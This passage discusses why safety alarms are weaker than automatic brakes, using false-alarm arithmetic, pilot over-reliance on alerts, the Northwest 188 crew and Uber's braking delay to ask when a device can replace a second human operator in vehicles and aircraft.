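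Alerts are weaker than automatic brakes because somebody still has to respond, and people learn to ignore alarms that are usually false. Suppose the automation fails dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and an alarm detects every failure but also sounds falsely on one trip in 100. Over 10,000 trips, people hear about 101 alarms, and only one is real. To make half of the alarms real, designers would have to cut the false ones a hundredfold. They can do this by requiring stronger evidence before the alarm sounds, but then real warnings come later. Uber made a similar tradeoff with its braking delay.

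A nearly perfect alert causes the opposite problem. Pilots come to wait for it, as they did with the levelling-off chime, and aren't in the habit of checking for themselves when it fails to sound. Pilots can also miss an alert, as the Northwest 188 crew missed the silent messages sent to them.

A colleague who shouts at every pedestrian soon becomes easy to ignore, just like an alarm that goes off too often. But a person can explain what is wrong, ask a question when unsure, or try different words when the first warning has no effect. A person can also notice that a colleague has become confused, which the European researchers found no single instrument could do reliably.

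How far a device can replace the second person depends largely on whether the vehicle can simply stop. When a slow shuttle meets an obstacle, braking is usually enough, and an automatic system can brake without a skilled operator. An airliner has to be flown until it lands. If its only pilot collapses, an alarm helps only if it reaches another pilot or a system that can land the aircraft.
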